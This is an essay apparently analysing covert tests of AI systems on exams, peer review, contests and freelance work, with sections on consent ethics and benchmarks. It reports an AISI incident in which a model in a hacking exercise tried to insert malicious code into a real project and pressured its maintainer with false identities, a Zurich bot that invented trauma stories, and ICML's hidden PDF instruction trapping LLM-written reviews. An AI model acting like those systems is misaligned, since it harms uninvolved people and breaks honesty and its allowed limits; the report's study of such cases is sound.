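F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the answers to the test, ξ for the underlying ability, and F for the distribution of answers. If the equation holds, people of equal ability y have the same distribution of answers, whichever group g they belong to. If it doesn't, the same total score can mean different things in different groups.

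GPT-4o's overall average on mathematics exams at UCL was close to the students', but it was far ahead of them in Multivariable Calculus and far behind in Integration. Someone who knew only the overall average might have expected it to do about as well as a typical student in both.

In other cases, the sample of work represented the job less well. Claude was good at hacking puzzles but could not get past an animated aquarium in a defence contest. Reviewers normally assume that researchers used the methods they describe, but the AI Scientist did not always do so.

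Professional exams rely even more on the candidate's background. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) points out that doctors take their board exams at the end of medical school, so a pass usually comes with years of training. The exam does not need to test everything the training covered, but a model that passes has not had that training.

### When only the product matters

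For some purposes, nobody needs to know whether the machine understands anything. A client who wants a working program can run it, and AtCoder's software rejects wrong programs no matter how persuasive their author is. A student who wants to cheat needs only a good mark. Scarfe and colleagues were studying that risk, so GPT-4's grades directly measured what they wanted to know.

Sühr and colleagues object mainly to treating models' scores on human tests as measures of human traits such as intelligence, but they agree that comparing models with people on these tests can provide valuable insights. Mancoridis and colleagues, who are also critics, note that a model which answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly should also answer about 95% of other questions of the same kind. The Reading result therefore supports a prediction that GPT-4 would get good marks on similar psychology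 questions, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could design a psychology experiment or advise a patient.

The reply also works only if the assessor checks what the user cares about. In the Remote Labor Index, a client who looked only at the bathroom picture would have missed the faulty 3D model delivered with it. Judging by the product alone works especially badly for a research paper, because its value depends on experiments that the reader did not see.

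### Answers seen in training

A model cannot repeat a memorised answer to a new exam question, but new questions often resemble old ones, as did the disguised logic problem that o1-preview recognised at ETH Zurich. Memorisation is a greater risk in tests that reuse old material, such as retired exam questions or finished freelance projects, because the answers may have been online for years.

Students also pass exams by remembering similar problems, so an AI system's recall is a legitimate part of being good at exams. It becomes contamination when the tester claims that the system can solve problems unlike any it has seen.

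Familiarity with the assessors' taste does not guarantee success, either, as the poor results of the "community aligned" replies on r/ChangeMyView showed.

### AI use by the comparison group

If the people in the comparison group also use AI, the test partly compares AI with itself. Suppose a share *c* of the students at Reading submitted unedited GPT-4 answers that scored as well as the researchers' scripts. The measured gap between GPT-4 and the class would then be (1 − *c*) times the gap between GPT-4 and the students who wrote their own answers. If *c* were 20%, a measured lead of five marks would understate GPT-4's real lead, which would be a little over six.

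In peer review, an AI system can reach a higher percentile without getting any better if weaker authors are submitting many machine-written papers to the same conference. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, analysed the submissions to ICLR's 2026 conference with Pangram's detector, which his company sells. He found that 9% of papers had more than half AI-written text, and that papers with more AI text got lower scores on average.

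A tester can avoid the problem by using supervised exams, as Wollongong and UCL did, or human work from before 2022. But the people who produced that older work faced different questions and standards. Also, where people normally work with AI, a group working without it no longer represents the people the system would compete with.

### AI use by the assessors

By 2026, a human expert judging a hidden submission may have asked a model, so a pass does not necessarily reflect the expert's own judgment. Emi ran an AI detector on ICLR's reviews. It classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, he ran it on reviews from 2022, and it classified none of the human ones as fully AI-generated.

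ICLR ran two detectors on every review. When both flagged a review as entirely AI-written, the organisers told the area chair (the senior reviewer in charge of the paper), who could consider this when judging the review's quality. ICLR did not ban all AI help. Its account does not give the total number of flagged reviews.

ICML caught a smaller group in a different way. It banned AI entirely, but only for reviewers who had said they were willing to work under that rule. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers then checked. They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use the same pair by chance.

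The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers connected to these reviewers. The 1% is a minimum because the trap caught only people who gave a model the PDF and copied its answer, and because the trap was publicly known for most of the review period. The figure also excludes reviewers who were allowed to use AI, so it does not contradict the 21% at ICLR.

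A paper is quite likely to get at least one AI-generated review. Using Emi's classifications, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that 8,015 ICLR papers, about 58% of the 13,763 that ICLR decided on, had at least one fully AI-generated review and at least one other.

AI reviewers tend to score papers higher than people do. When Baumann and colleagues had two AI reviewers score 60 of the papers, the averages were 7.3 and 6.1 out of 10, against 4.3 from people. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), three other models averaged between 6.8 and 7.9 on ICLR papers, and people again averaged 4.3. The AI scores also correlated only weakly with the human ones, at 0.15 in the test by Baumann and colleagues, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

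The effect is smaller when people use AI for help but still make their own judgement. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises an analysis of an earlier ICLR, which found that AI-assisted reviews scored the same papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews and raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

It is less clear whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review and found that AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human ones. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from real conferences and at first found a similar pattern. At ICLR, AI assistance raised a review's score by 0.25 points for human-written papers and by 0.63 for AI-assisted ones. The apparent favouritism disappeared once the study took quality into account, because the AI-assisted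 papers were weaker on average and AI-assisted reviews gave weak papers higher scores whether or not AI had helped write them.

Leniency towards weak papers, whatever its cause, would distort a hidden test, and so would a preference for a particular style. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers without changing the science, and AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average. A system that writes in that style from the start may get the same advantage.

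A careless reviewer might pass invented research, as an experiment at a 2023 conference on decision-making shows. For *Evaluating science*, Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write 20 abstracts about studies that never took place. Human reviewers rated the quality of this research at 4.01 out of 10, compared with 6.88 for the research in human-written abstracts. GPT-4, given the same questions, rated the real and invented research almost equally.

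The reviewers of the AI Scientist's, Carl's and Zochi's papers may have used AI themselves, since this was already common at such conferences in 2024. Future testers could ask assessors afterwards whether they used AI, or have them judge the work under supervision.

### Help from the people running the test

A pass can also reflect the testers' own work. In several cases people chose the topic, discarded weak drafts, checked citations or answered reviewers' criticisms, all of which are part of the work the system supposedly did.

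The best way to find out how much help matters is to run the test with and without it. Alimardani nearly did this at Wollongong, where the AI papers written with detailed prompts and course material did far better than those written from the questions alone. A tester who reported only the better set would have credited the model with work that a law lecturer did in preparing the prompts and material.

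In the Zurich experiment, a language model picked the best of sixteen replies, so the selection was part of the system rather than human help, and anyone using the system would benefit from it. When people choose, the result measures how well they and the AI perform together. That may be useful to measure, since many companies will use AI this way, but the test should then also include people with the same expertise and the same amount of time, working without AI.

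### What an AI label does to a rating

An unannounced test is harder to run and requires hiding the work's source from the assessors, but it keeps their opinions of AI from affecting the result. Experiments that change only whether the same work is labelled as AI or human show how large that effect can be.

*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) uses *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions in thirty of those styles. The researchers showed 556 people pairs of passages and asked which better matched the named style.

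| Labels on the passages | How often people chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| None, and no mention of AI | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Without labels, GPT-4 had a small but statistically significant lead over Queneau in English translation, and correct labels reduced that lead to roughly a tie. The difference between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points, a small effect by the usual standards (Cohen's *h* of 0.28). When thirteen AI models did the same task, the difference was 34.3 points. An assessor who has a model judge a labelled text may therefore make the bias worse.

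*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports a similar bias in 16 experiments on creative writing with about 27,000 people. Readers rated identical texts 6.2% lower on average when they learned that AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty. If exam markers reacted the same way, labelling a script as AI work would take about four marks off a score of 65, which is most of GPT-4's lead at Reading. But markers who follow a marking scheme may be less affected than people reading stories for pleasure.

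Some experiments find no penalty for an AI label. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people a very short story labelled as human, AI or neither, and found no reliable effect on how creative or enjoyable they thought it was. With only about 85 people per label, the study could easily have missed a small effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) used a larger sample of 1,601 Americans and found that a label made no significant difference to how far a policy message changed their views. That is further reason to doubt that the Zurich team needed secrecy to measure persuasion.

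People may also judge the author more harshly than the work. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers assessed the same code and rated its author's competence 9% lower if they believed the author had used AI. That difference would matter to an employer deciding whether to hire the author, but not to a user who only runs the code.

Labeling work as AI-made seems to lower its ratings modestly where taste plays a large part, and it cannot affect a score that software calculates. Removing the label will not make up for poor quality. The invented abstracts at the decision-making conference scored 2.87 points below the real ones, while a 6.2% penalty on a score of 6.88 is only about 0.4 points.

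Assessors may guess which work is by AI even when it isn't labelled. The reviewers at that conference had agreed to review four abstracts, one of them by AI, without knowing which. They rated how likely it was that AI had written each abstract on a scale from 0 to 10, giving the AI abstracts 6.69 on average and the human ones 2.73. Many were not really judging blind, so suspicion may have contributed to the low ratings.

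A general warning can also create suspicion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe they are looking at a mix of human and AI work. The AI Scientist's reviewers believed this and Carl's did not, but the size of the effect in peer review is unknown.

### Failures that nobody reports

Because companies have little reason to announce failures, the published record of covert tests probably makes AI look more successful than it was. For example, Zochi's paper got into a conference that accepts one submission in five. If companies with similar systems had quietly submitted four other papers and all had been rejected, their combined success rate would be no better than the human average.

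With fraud, the bias runs the other way, because only the fakes that someone catches, such as the Margaux Blanchard articles, enter the record.

Researchers who do not sell the system have less reason to hide bad results. The teams at Wollongong and ETH Zurich reported AI papers that failed. Shcherbiak and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and published the low ratings GPT-3.5 received. They were mainly studying reviewers, so a poor result was as useful to them as a good one. Companies sometimes report failures too, as Autoscience and Anthropic did.

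ICLR publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so its data on ordinary submissions include the failures. Emi found several hundred fully AI-generated papers there, and they tended to score poorly. But like the papers at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, they are a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

A tester can announce the AI submissions that passed and keep quiet about the rest. For planned tests, organisers could prevent this by keeping a list of AI submissions, confidential so that assessors still judge blind, and publishing all the results after the verdicts.

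### The cases compared

The last column of the table shows who or what checked that the work was correct.

| Case | Sample size | Selection | Blinding | Comparison group | Checks on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading exams | 63 scripts | None discarded | Covert | 1,134 student scripts, some probably written with AI | Markers |
| Wollongong law exam | 10 papers | None reported | Covert | 225 supervised students | Tutors |
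| UCL mathematics exams | 40 scripts | First five complete answers to each question | Markers apparently unaware | 128 supervised students | Markers, including checks of proofs |
| ETH algorithms exams | 4 scripts | Best of three answers to each exercise | Covert | 256 take-home scripts | Graders, including checks of proofs |
| AI Scientist | 3 papers | People chose from 37 write-ups | Reviewers warned, but not told which papers | 40 other submissions | Team audited the code after review |
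| Carl's first papers | 4 papers | Staff stopped some projects | Covert | Other workshop submissions | Staff checked the code before submission |
| Zochi at ACL | 1 paper | Company chose what to submit | No warning reported | More than 8,300 submissions | Staff checked the results and code |
| Invented abstracts (Shcherbiak and colleagues) | 20 abstracts | One for each subfield | Reviewers knew that one of their four was by AI | 225 human abstracts | None possible, as the studies were invented |
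| AlphaStar, final version | 90 games | None reported | Players warned, but not told which games | Ranked players | Game decides the winner |
| Cicero | 40 games | None reported | Players not told | 82 players | Game rules decide the score |
| Claude in 2025 | 7 contests | None reported | Hidden from competitors, though some organisers knew | 9 to 10,460 teams | Mostly automatic |
| ALE-Agent's win | 1 contest | Best result in a series | Organisers knew | 804 people | Automatic |
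| Aiden | About 25 submissions | Agent submitted what passed its own checks | Apparently not identified as an agent | About 1,000 participants, most using AI | OpenAI reran the records |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | AI critic requested revisions | None | One professional's work for each project | Three human judges |
| Zurich experiment | 478 posts analysed | Model chose the best of 16 replies | Covert | Ordinary commenters on the forum | Review for harmful content, which let false life stories through |

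## Consent, deception and the cost to assessors

Many of these tests used the time of people who had not agreed to take part. If the AI Scientist's three workshop papers got three reviews each, and each review took three hours, that test used 27 hours of reviewers' time. Marking the 63 exam scripts in the Reading test would take about as long, 26 hours, at 25 minutes each. Reading brought in paid markers to cover the extra work, but peer reviewers are usually unpaid. According to Slashdot, reviewers for ICLR's 2026 conference had an average of five papers each to review in two weeks, so one more paper would add a fifth to the average load.

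Competitors can lose out even when there is no prize. In a league that uses Elo ratings, a hidden AI takes points from the people it beats. A strong AI starts with a rating that is too low, so its first opponents lose too many points. If K is 32, someone who loses to a newcomer rated 200 points lower gives up about 24 points, even if the newcomer is the better player. The league can refund those points after the test, but a conference can't easily give a place to an author it has already turned away. Clients may build on faulty work, and readers may rely on a published paper whose flaws the reviewers missed.

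Unannounced tests can also embarrass assessors. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told *Horizons* that participants in the Zurich experiment could have felt humiliated or upset. A reviewer who praised a badly flawed AI paper might feel the same if the review were published. The AI Scientist team asked its reviewers for permission to publish their reviews, and *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) omits the one whose reviewer did not reply.

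### Rules for research that deceives people

The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which covers research that a federal department or agency conducts or supports. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, for example by interacting with them (reproduced in Universidad Central del Caribe, *Resumen 2018 Federal Policy for the Protection of Humans Subjects*, 2021).

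Under the Common Rule, whether an assessor counts as a subject depends largely on whether the tester collects information about the assessor. A reviewer's score is information about a paper, so a tester who reports only the score can argue that the reviewer is not a subject. That argument fails if the tester also reports how often assessors noticed the AI, because a detection rate describes the assessors. The University of Reading's markers would therefore probably have counted as subjects if the Common Rule had applied in England and the university had classed the study as research. The posters on r/ChangeMyView would count under any interpretation, since the Zurich team measured changes in their opinions and guessed their age, gender and politics.

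An ethics board can waive consent. CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations*, a page from California State University San Marcos, lists four conditions:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- The research could not practicably be carried out without the waiver.
- Whenever appropriate, the researchers give the subjects more information afterwards.

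That is the older wording. The revised rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019), adds that if a study uses identifiable private information, it must be impracticable to do the research without using that information in identifiable form.

Testers most often rely on the third condition. It makes sense when asking for consent would change the behaviour under study, as when a marker who knows about the AI scripts starts looking for them. It should not cover cases where the researcher expects people to refuse, because researchers could then avoid asking the people most likely to object.

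Psychologists have a stricter code for deception. Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* reproduces the American Psychological Association's standards, which allow deception only if the study has significant expected value and there is no feasible, effective way to do it without deception. Psychologists may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

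The American code does not bind a British team, but the Reading researchers would have missed its deadline for debriefing participants, because they told the markers only after analysing the data. Their account of the study's ethics also does not mention letting markers withdraw their data. Scarfe and colleagues report support from the markers, but this is weaker evidence of consent than it sounds. The head of school, who had approved the study, chaired both debriefing sessions, and a marker with a complaint might have preferred to make it anonymously.

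Letting people withdraw their data can distort the result, because assessors who missed the AI have more reason to withdraw than those who caught it. If markers at Reading had withdrawn the data for 20 of the AI scripts they failed to flag, the detection rate would have risen from 6% (4 of 63) to 9% (4 of 43). A tester can limit this distortion by reporting how many people withdrew and by promising in advance not to identify anyone.

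### Why similar tests got different labels

The University of Reading treated its test as quality assurance, while UCL put a very similar one through a research ethics committee. The markers' experience was much the same in both cases. A university checking its own exams can fairly call that quality assurance, but the Reading team also published its results in a journal as a warning to other universities, which looks like a contribution to generalisable knowledge.

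A company that funds its own research is generally outside the Common Rule, so Autoscience and Intology probably had no duty under it to consult an ethics board before submitting their systems' papers. The AI Scientist's test did go to a board, presumably because university researchers took part. The tests that served mainly to publicize a product may therefore have had the least outside scrutiny, although reviewers did the same work in all of them.

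The table applies the main conditions for a waiver to four of the tests.

| Test | Risk to assessors | Could it have worked with notice? | How assessors found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading exams | Low | Not as a test of detection | University held two sessions after the analysis |
| AI Scientist | Low | Yes, and reviewers had notice | Organisers warned them beforehand |
| Carl's first papers | Low | Probably, as a test of quality | Company announced Carl's role |
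| Zurich experiment | Probably more than minimal | Doubtful for posters, but moderators could have known | Moderators told the forum |

Hurst thinks the Zurich study would probably not have counted as low-risk, because its AI posed as a trauma therapist. She admits that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen this. Boards that approve tests of AI face this difficulty in general, because they cannot read a model's replies in advance as they can a questionnaire. A board could instead limit what the system may claim about itself, and require the researchers to stop if the system breaks those limits.

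The University of Zurich's committee now plans a stricter review process and will coordinate with online communities before such experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). SWI swissinfo.ch reports that an official named Blonski was concerned that the profiling of posters may have violated data protection law, but first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individual researchers.

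### Flawed patches for Linux

The best precedent for hidden tests in code review is an experiment on Linux maintainers that did not involve AI. Linux is a free operating system whose maintainers check patches, or small proposed changes, from anyone who sends them. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent the maintainers patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. Some appeared to fix a minor fault but also introduced a bug that was hard to see. Wu and Lu wanted to show that an attacker could get vulnerable code into Linux this way.

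The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted their paper, and the four reviewers' scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. People began to object in November 2020, when the authors posted the abstract on Twitter. The conference chairs then asked the authors to consult their university's ethics board, which decided the study was not research on human subjects.

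The conference's programme committee called this late request a mistake (IEEE S&P, 2021). When the full committee investigated in 2021, it found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. Members disagreed about whether the maintainers were human subjects but had no doubt the study had violated people's autonomy. They also criticised the deception, the lack of debriefing and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

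The experiment was also weak as evidence. The committee counted five patches. One was unrelated and sent by accident, one was valid and went into Linux, and the maintainers rejected the three with bugs, though not necessarily because of the bugs. Three rejections for unclear reasons cannot show either that review is easy to fool or that it works. The committee thinks a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less likely to do harm. That seems right, because in a simulation the researchers could have submitted dozens of flawed patches and recorded why reviewers rejected each one.

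Linux's administrators banned the whole University of Minnesota from contributing, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021). The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board also reviewed every known earlier contribution from the research team that Linux had accepted, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. Because of three bad patches, maintainers had to recheck work that the university says its researchers had sent in good faith. In the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the team apologised for the extra work.

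Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, told Times Higher Education that he was unhappy to learn afterwards that he had been "researched on". Michael Oakes, who was about to become the university's interim vice-president for research, replied that Linux's leaders misunderstood ethics boards and that university departments should oversee computer science experiments. But he agreed that the researchers should have asked Linux for permission.

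The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them. Under the guidelines, maintainers who accept patches from the public consent to receive good-faith contributions, but not deliberately flawed ones.

Reviewers agree to read work that its authors believe is sound and want to publish. Zochi's ACL paper probably meets that standard, since Intology's staff had checked the results and kept the paper for publication. A paper submitted only to see the scores does not meet it, even if the science is good. Exam scripts from invented students don't meet it either, so the University of Reading needed separate permission.

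### An outsider nobody had chosen

Unlike the Minnesota researchers, who chose to contact maintainers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) involved one unintentionally in July 2026. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had given models a simulated hacking challenge and access to the open internet. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), one model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

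Rules on consent assume that a researcher chooses whom to approach. In this case no researcher chose the maintainer, so nobody had asked whether the maintainer would agree or whether the result would be worth the maintainer's time. AISI later contacted the people affected, but it was too late to ask for their consent.

With an AI agent, the important decision comes earlier, when the tester chooses what the agent can reach. AISI had left internet access on so that models could download tools, and did not expect the models to use it to target people. It now plans to require a justification for such access and to monitor tests as they run. The same precautions would make sense for the freelance test described earlier, because an agent with an email account might contact a client's customers or colleagues, who would not be covered by any agreement with the platform.

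### What secrecy is good for

If a university told its markers to look for AI scripts, they would read more carefully than usual, and the test would not show how many they normally miss. Employers and patients rely on degrees, so the public has a strong interest in knowing how well exams work under normal conditions. An institution may prefer not to know, however, and if every test needed the consent of the people it might embarrass, those with the weakest checks would have the most reason to refuse. The conference that accepted a SCIgen paper, for example, is unlikely to have agreed to such a test. Researchers justify audit studies with the same reasoning.

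The harm can also be small. The University of Reading paid for the extra marking and took no places from students. The only people there who seem to have ended up worse off were markers who disliked being deceived.

This is a good argument for secrecy in tests of detection, but a weaker one in tests of quality. Assessors judging quality must not know which items are by AI, but they can know that some may be. Autoscience and Intology were mostly trying to show that their systems write good papers, so they had less need for secrecy than the Reading team did. The AI Scientist's reviewers were warned that some papers might be by AI, and they still gave usable scores.

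### Objections to secrecy

Scott Desposato, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Times Higher Education that people generally dislike being "treated like guinea pigs, especially without their permission". Reviewers and moderators give their time to a community for a purpose they support, and a hidden test uses that time for something else. The Linux guidelines discourage even surveys because they make demands on busy developers and give them nothing in return. Developers can ignore a survey, but assessors have to judge a hidden submission because it looks like part of their job.

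The objection is stronger when a company benefits than when a university tests its own exams, because the university can use the result to improve them. The claim that the harm is small is also weaker when many companies do the same thing. Three extra papers are a minor burden, but if a hundred companies each submitted three, conferences would need about 900 more reviews, at three reviews per paper.

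Secret tests can also make assessors suspicious of honest people. A maintainer who has received fake patches may treat the next newcomer's patch as an attack, and forum members who have argued with invented trauma victims may doubt real ones. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, wrote of the Zurich experiment: "There is no question: this experiment was unethical." As their title indicates, they support experiments that are ethical and transparent.

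Some questions can be answered with less work for human assessors and without deceiving them. A 2025 conference called Agents4Science openly invited papers with an AI as the main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three language models reviewed each complete submission, and human experts also assessed the 79 with the highest scores. The conference accepted 48. Everyone knew that the papers were mainly the work of AI, and authors had to disclose how much people had helped.

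Agents4Science produced far more AI papers than any hidden test, and human experts read less than a third of the complete submissions. But it had no human papers for comparison, and the experts knew the papers came from AI. AI reviewers may also have filtered out papers that people would have liked. The results can show what AI-led research looks like and where it goes wrong, but not whether it would get into an ordinary conference. Open and simulated designs can replace hidden submissions only when the tester doesn't need a comparison with human work.

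### Designs between secrecy and full disclosure

Asking the organisers for consent affects the measurement least, because assessors can stay as blind as before. The main problem is that organisers who agree may differ from those who refuse, for example by being friendlier to AI or more confident in their assessors, so testers should report how many they asked. Organisers also differ in how far they can consent for others. A university can assign extra marking to paid staff as part of their job, but a workshop chair or forum moderator has less right to volunteer other people's time, so volunteer assessors need some notice themselves.

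General notice with a chance to opt out gives assessors that choice. Its drawbacks, as in the AI Scientist's test, are that assessors may become suspicious and that opt-outs change who does the judging. If a fifth of reviewers would take two points off any paper they suspected was by AI, and all of them opted out, the average score for such papers would rise by 0.4 points. Publishing the number of opt-outs would help readers judge how large this effect is.

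A notice that gives a number, like the one about three papers out of 43, may also lead reviewers to look for the test papers. A standing notice would probably cause less suspicion. A conference could tell reviewers when they sign up that it sometimes includes test papers, without saying in which year. Reviewers would then have agreed to the possibility, and most would have stopped thinking about it by the time of a test. Even a standing notice may give too much warning for tests of detection. Those tests still need permission from someone senior to the assessors, as at Reading, and a debriefing as soon as the marking is over, earlier than at Reading.

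Paying assessors removes the complaint about free labour, but a payment for reviewing one particular paper would reveal that the paper was the test. The tester could instead pay the conference for the total reviewing time, and the organisers could share the money among all reviewers. A company without much money could have its own researchers review several human papers for each one it submits. Neither arrangement should affect the scores much, although paid reviewers may be more careful than unpaid ones.

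Capping the share of AI submissions protects assessors but makes the results less precise. Reading's limit of about 5% would allow only two papers at a workshop with 43 submissions, where the AI Scientist's three came to 7%. A tester could spread the papers over several venues so that no single group of reviewers had to assess many of them. With thirty papers across ten workshops, the tester could estimate a pass rate near one half to within about 18 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, whereas with three papers the range would cover almost every possible rate. The workshops would have to be similar enough for their results to be combined.

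A promise to withdraw the work keeps flawed papers out of the literature and, if the organisers know of the promise in time, stops the AI from taking anyone's place. But the organisers may then never make a final decision, as happened with the AI Scientist's best paper, and nobody can later see whether other researchers confirm or use the result. Publishing the paper separately with a clear AI label would preserve some of that evidence and give reviewers something to show for their work.

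Prior registration means recording the plan before the test, including the number of submissions, the permitted human help and the measure of success. It makes failures much harder to hide, and it has almost no effect on the measurement if the record stays sealed until the verdicts are in. But registration protects the readers of the result more than the assessors. The Zurich team's advance plan, for example, had a loose rule on checking for harmful comments.

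## Hidden submissions and benchmarks as forecasts

Hidden tests use up assessors' time and sometimes their goodwill, which is easier to justify if the results help universities, journals and employers prepare for AI's effects on them. Benchmarks can also be used to forecast those effects, without making these demands on anyone. Two other kinds of test fall between hidden tests and benchmarks. In one, paid experts compare AI work with human work without knowing which is which. In the other, an AI judge replaces the experts.

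| | Hidden submission | Blind comparison by paid experts | AI judge or scoring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Assessors' time and trust | Experts' pay | Computing |
| Typical sample | 1 to 63 items in the exam and peer review cases | Hundreds of tasks | Hundreds or thousands of items |
| Repeatability | Poor, because people learn of the test and rules change | Good, with new graders | Very good |
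| How it ages | Human competitors start using AI | Models overtake the professionals | Models reach the top of the scale |
| Closeness to real use | Real verdicts, but often shallow checks | Realistic products, but no client | Often limited to what is easy to score |

Benchmarks quickly become outdated. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, now classes 14 tests as "legacy" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. These include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions from 2025. A hidden test has no fixed maximum score, but institutions can make it impossible to repeat, as universities are doing by returning to supervised exams.

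### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses blind comparison, as a hidden test does, but its graders have agreed to take part. Its 1,320 tasks draw on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, so the 220 tasks that OpenAI published represent roughly 1,500 hours of expert work. That work can be reused to test every new model, unlike the markers' hours at Reading.

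The grader, an expert in the field, sees the task and two unlabelled products, one by a model and one by a professional. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the grader then ranks one above the other or declares a tie.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, according to Gizmodo. By December 2025 the best-known figure was 70.9%, which *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines in detail, and the top model scored roughly 74% in OpenAI's updated results. The margin of error with 220 tasks is about six or seven points, so the improvement is too large to be chance.

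Because ties count as successes, 50% is a slightly generous threshold for matching the professionals. If a tenth of comparisons end in a tie, a model exactly as good as the professionals will win 45% and tie 10%, for a score of 55%.

The graders may also have rewarded appearance, since a polished slide can hide weak analysis from a hurried grader or a client. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the product was plain text, but 48% when it was a PowerPoint presentation. GPT-5 scored 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. These gaps are weak evidence, because tasks that call for plain text may be harder for models.

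Tests of work can lead to very different forecasts. In late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 was close to matching professionals on GDPval, the best system on the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of freelance projects. The two tests used different work and pass standards. An employer who looked at only one of them would have expected AI either to take over a great deal of office work at once or to change almost nothing, depending on the test.

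The choice of tasks also matters. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that selecting occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake, because most of the early revenue from AI will come from a few fields where the best models pay for themselves. Their benchmark, released in November 2026, covers eleven such fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model at release scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), published later that month, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead despite doing badly at software engineering. If Kan and colleagues are right about the revenue, an average over the whole economy will be a poor guide to the fields that AI changes most.

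### Whether better scores predict more use

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, tests whether GDPval predicts how businesses use the company's models. It follows business users through three model releases in 2026. Between April and November, weekly requests to the most advanced models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. The study also compares GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval in 19 kinds of department with growth in each department's use of advanced models. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

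Mokski and Sarkar may overstate their evidence when they conclude that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage", though they add that benchmarks miss other influences. A correlation of 0.34 means that benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth (0.34²). With only 19 departments, the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship. The study also compares changes that happened at roughly the same time, so it doesn't test whether benchmark gains predict later usage growth.

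Usage is a poor measure of value. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI text in June 2026 as in November 2025. These employees probably didn't get 13 times as much legal work done.

Epoch AI tried to make its test more like a real job by giving models its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. Benchmark makers often choose a difficulty that separates new models from old ones rather than models from people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the test.

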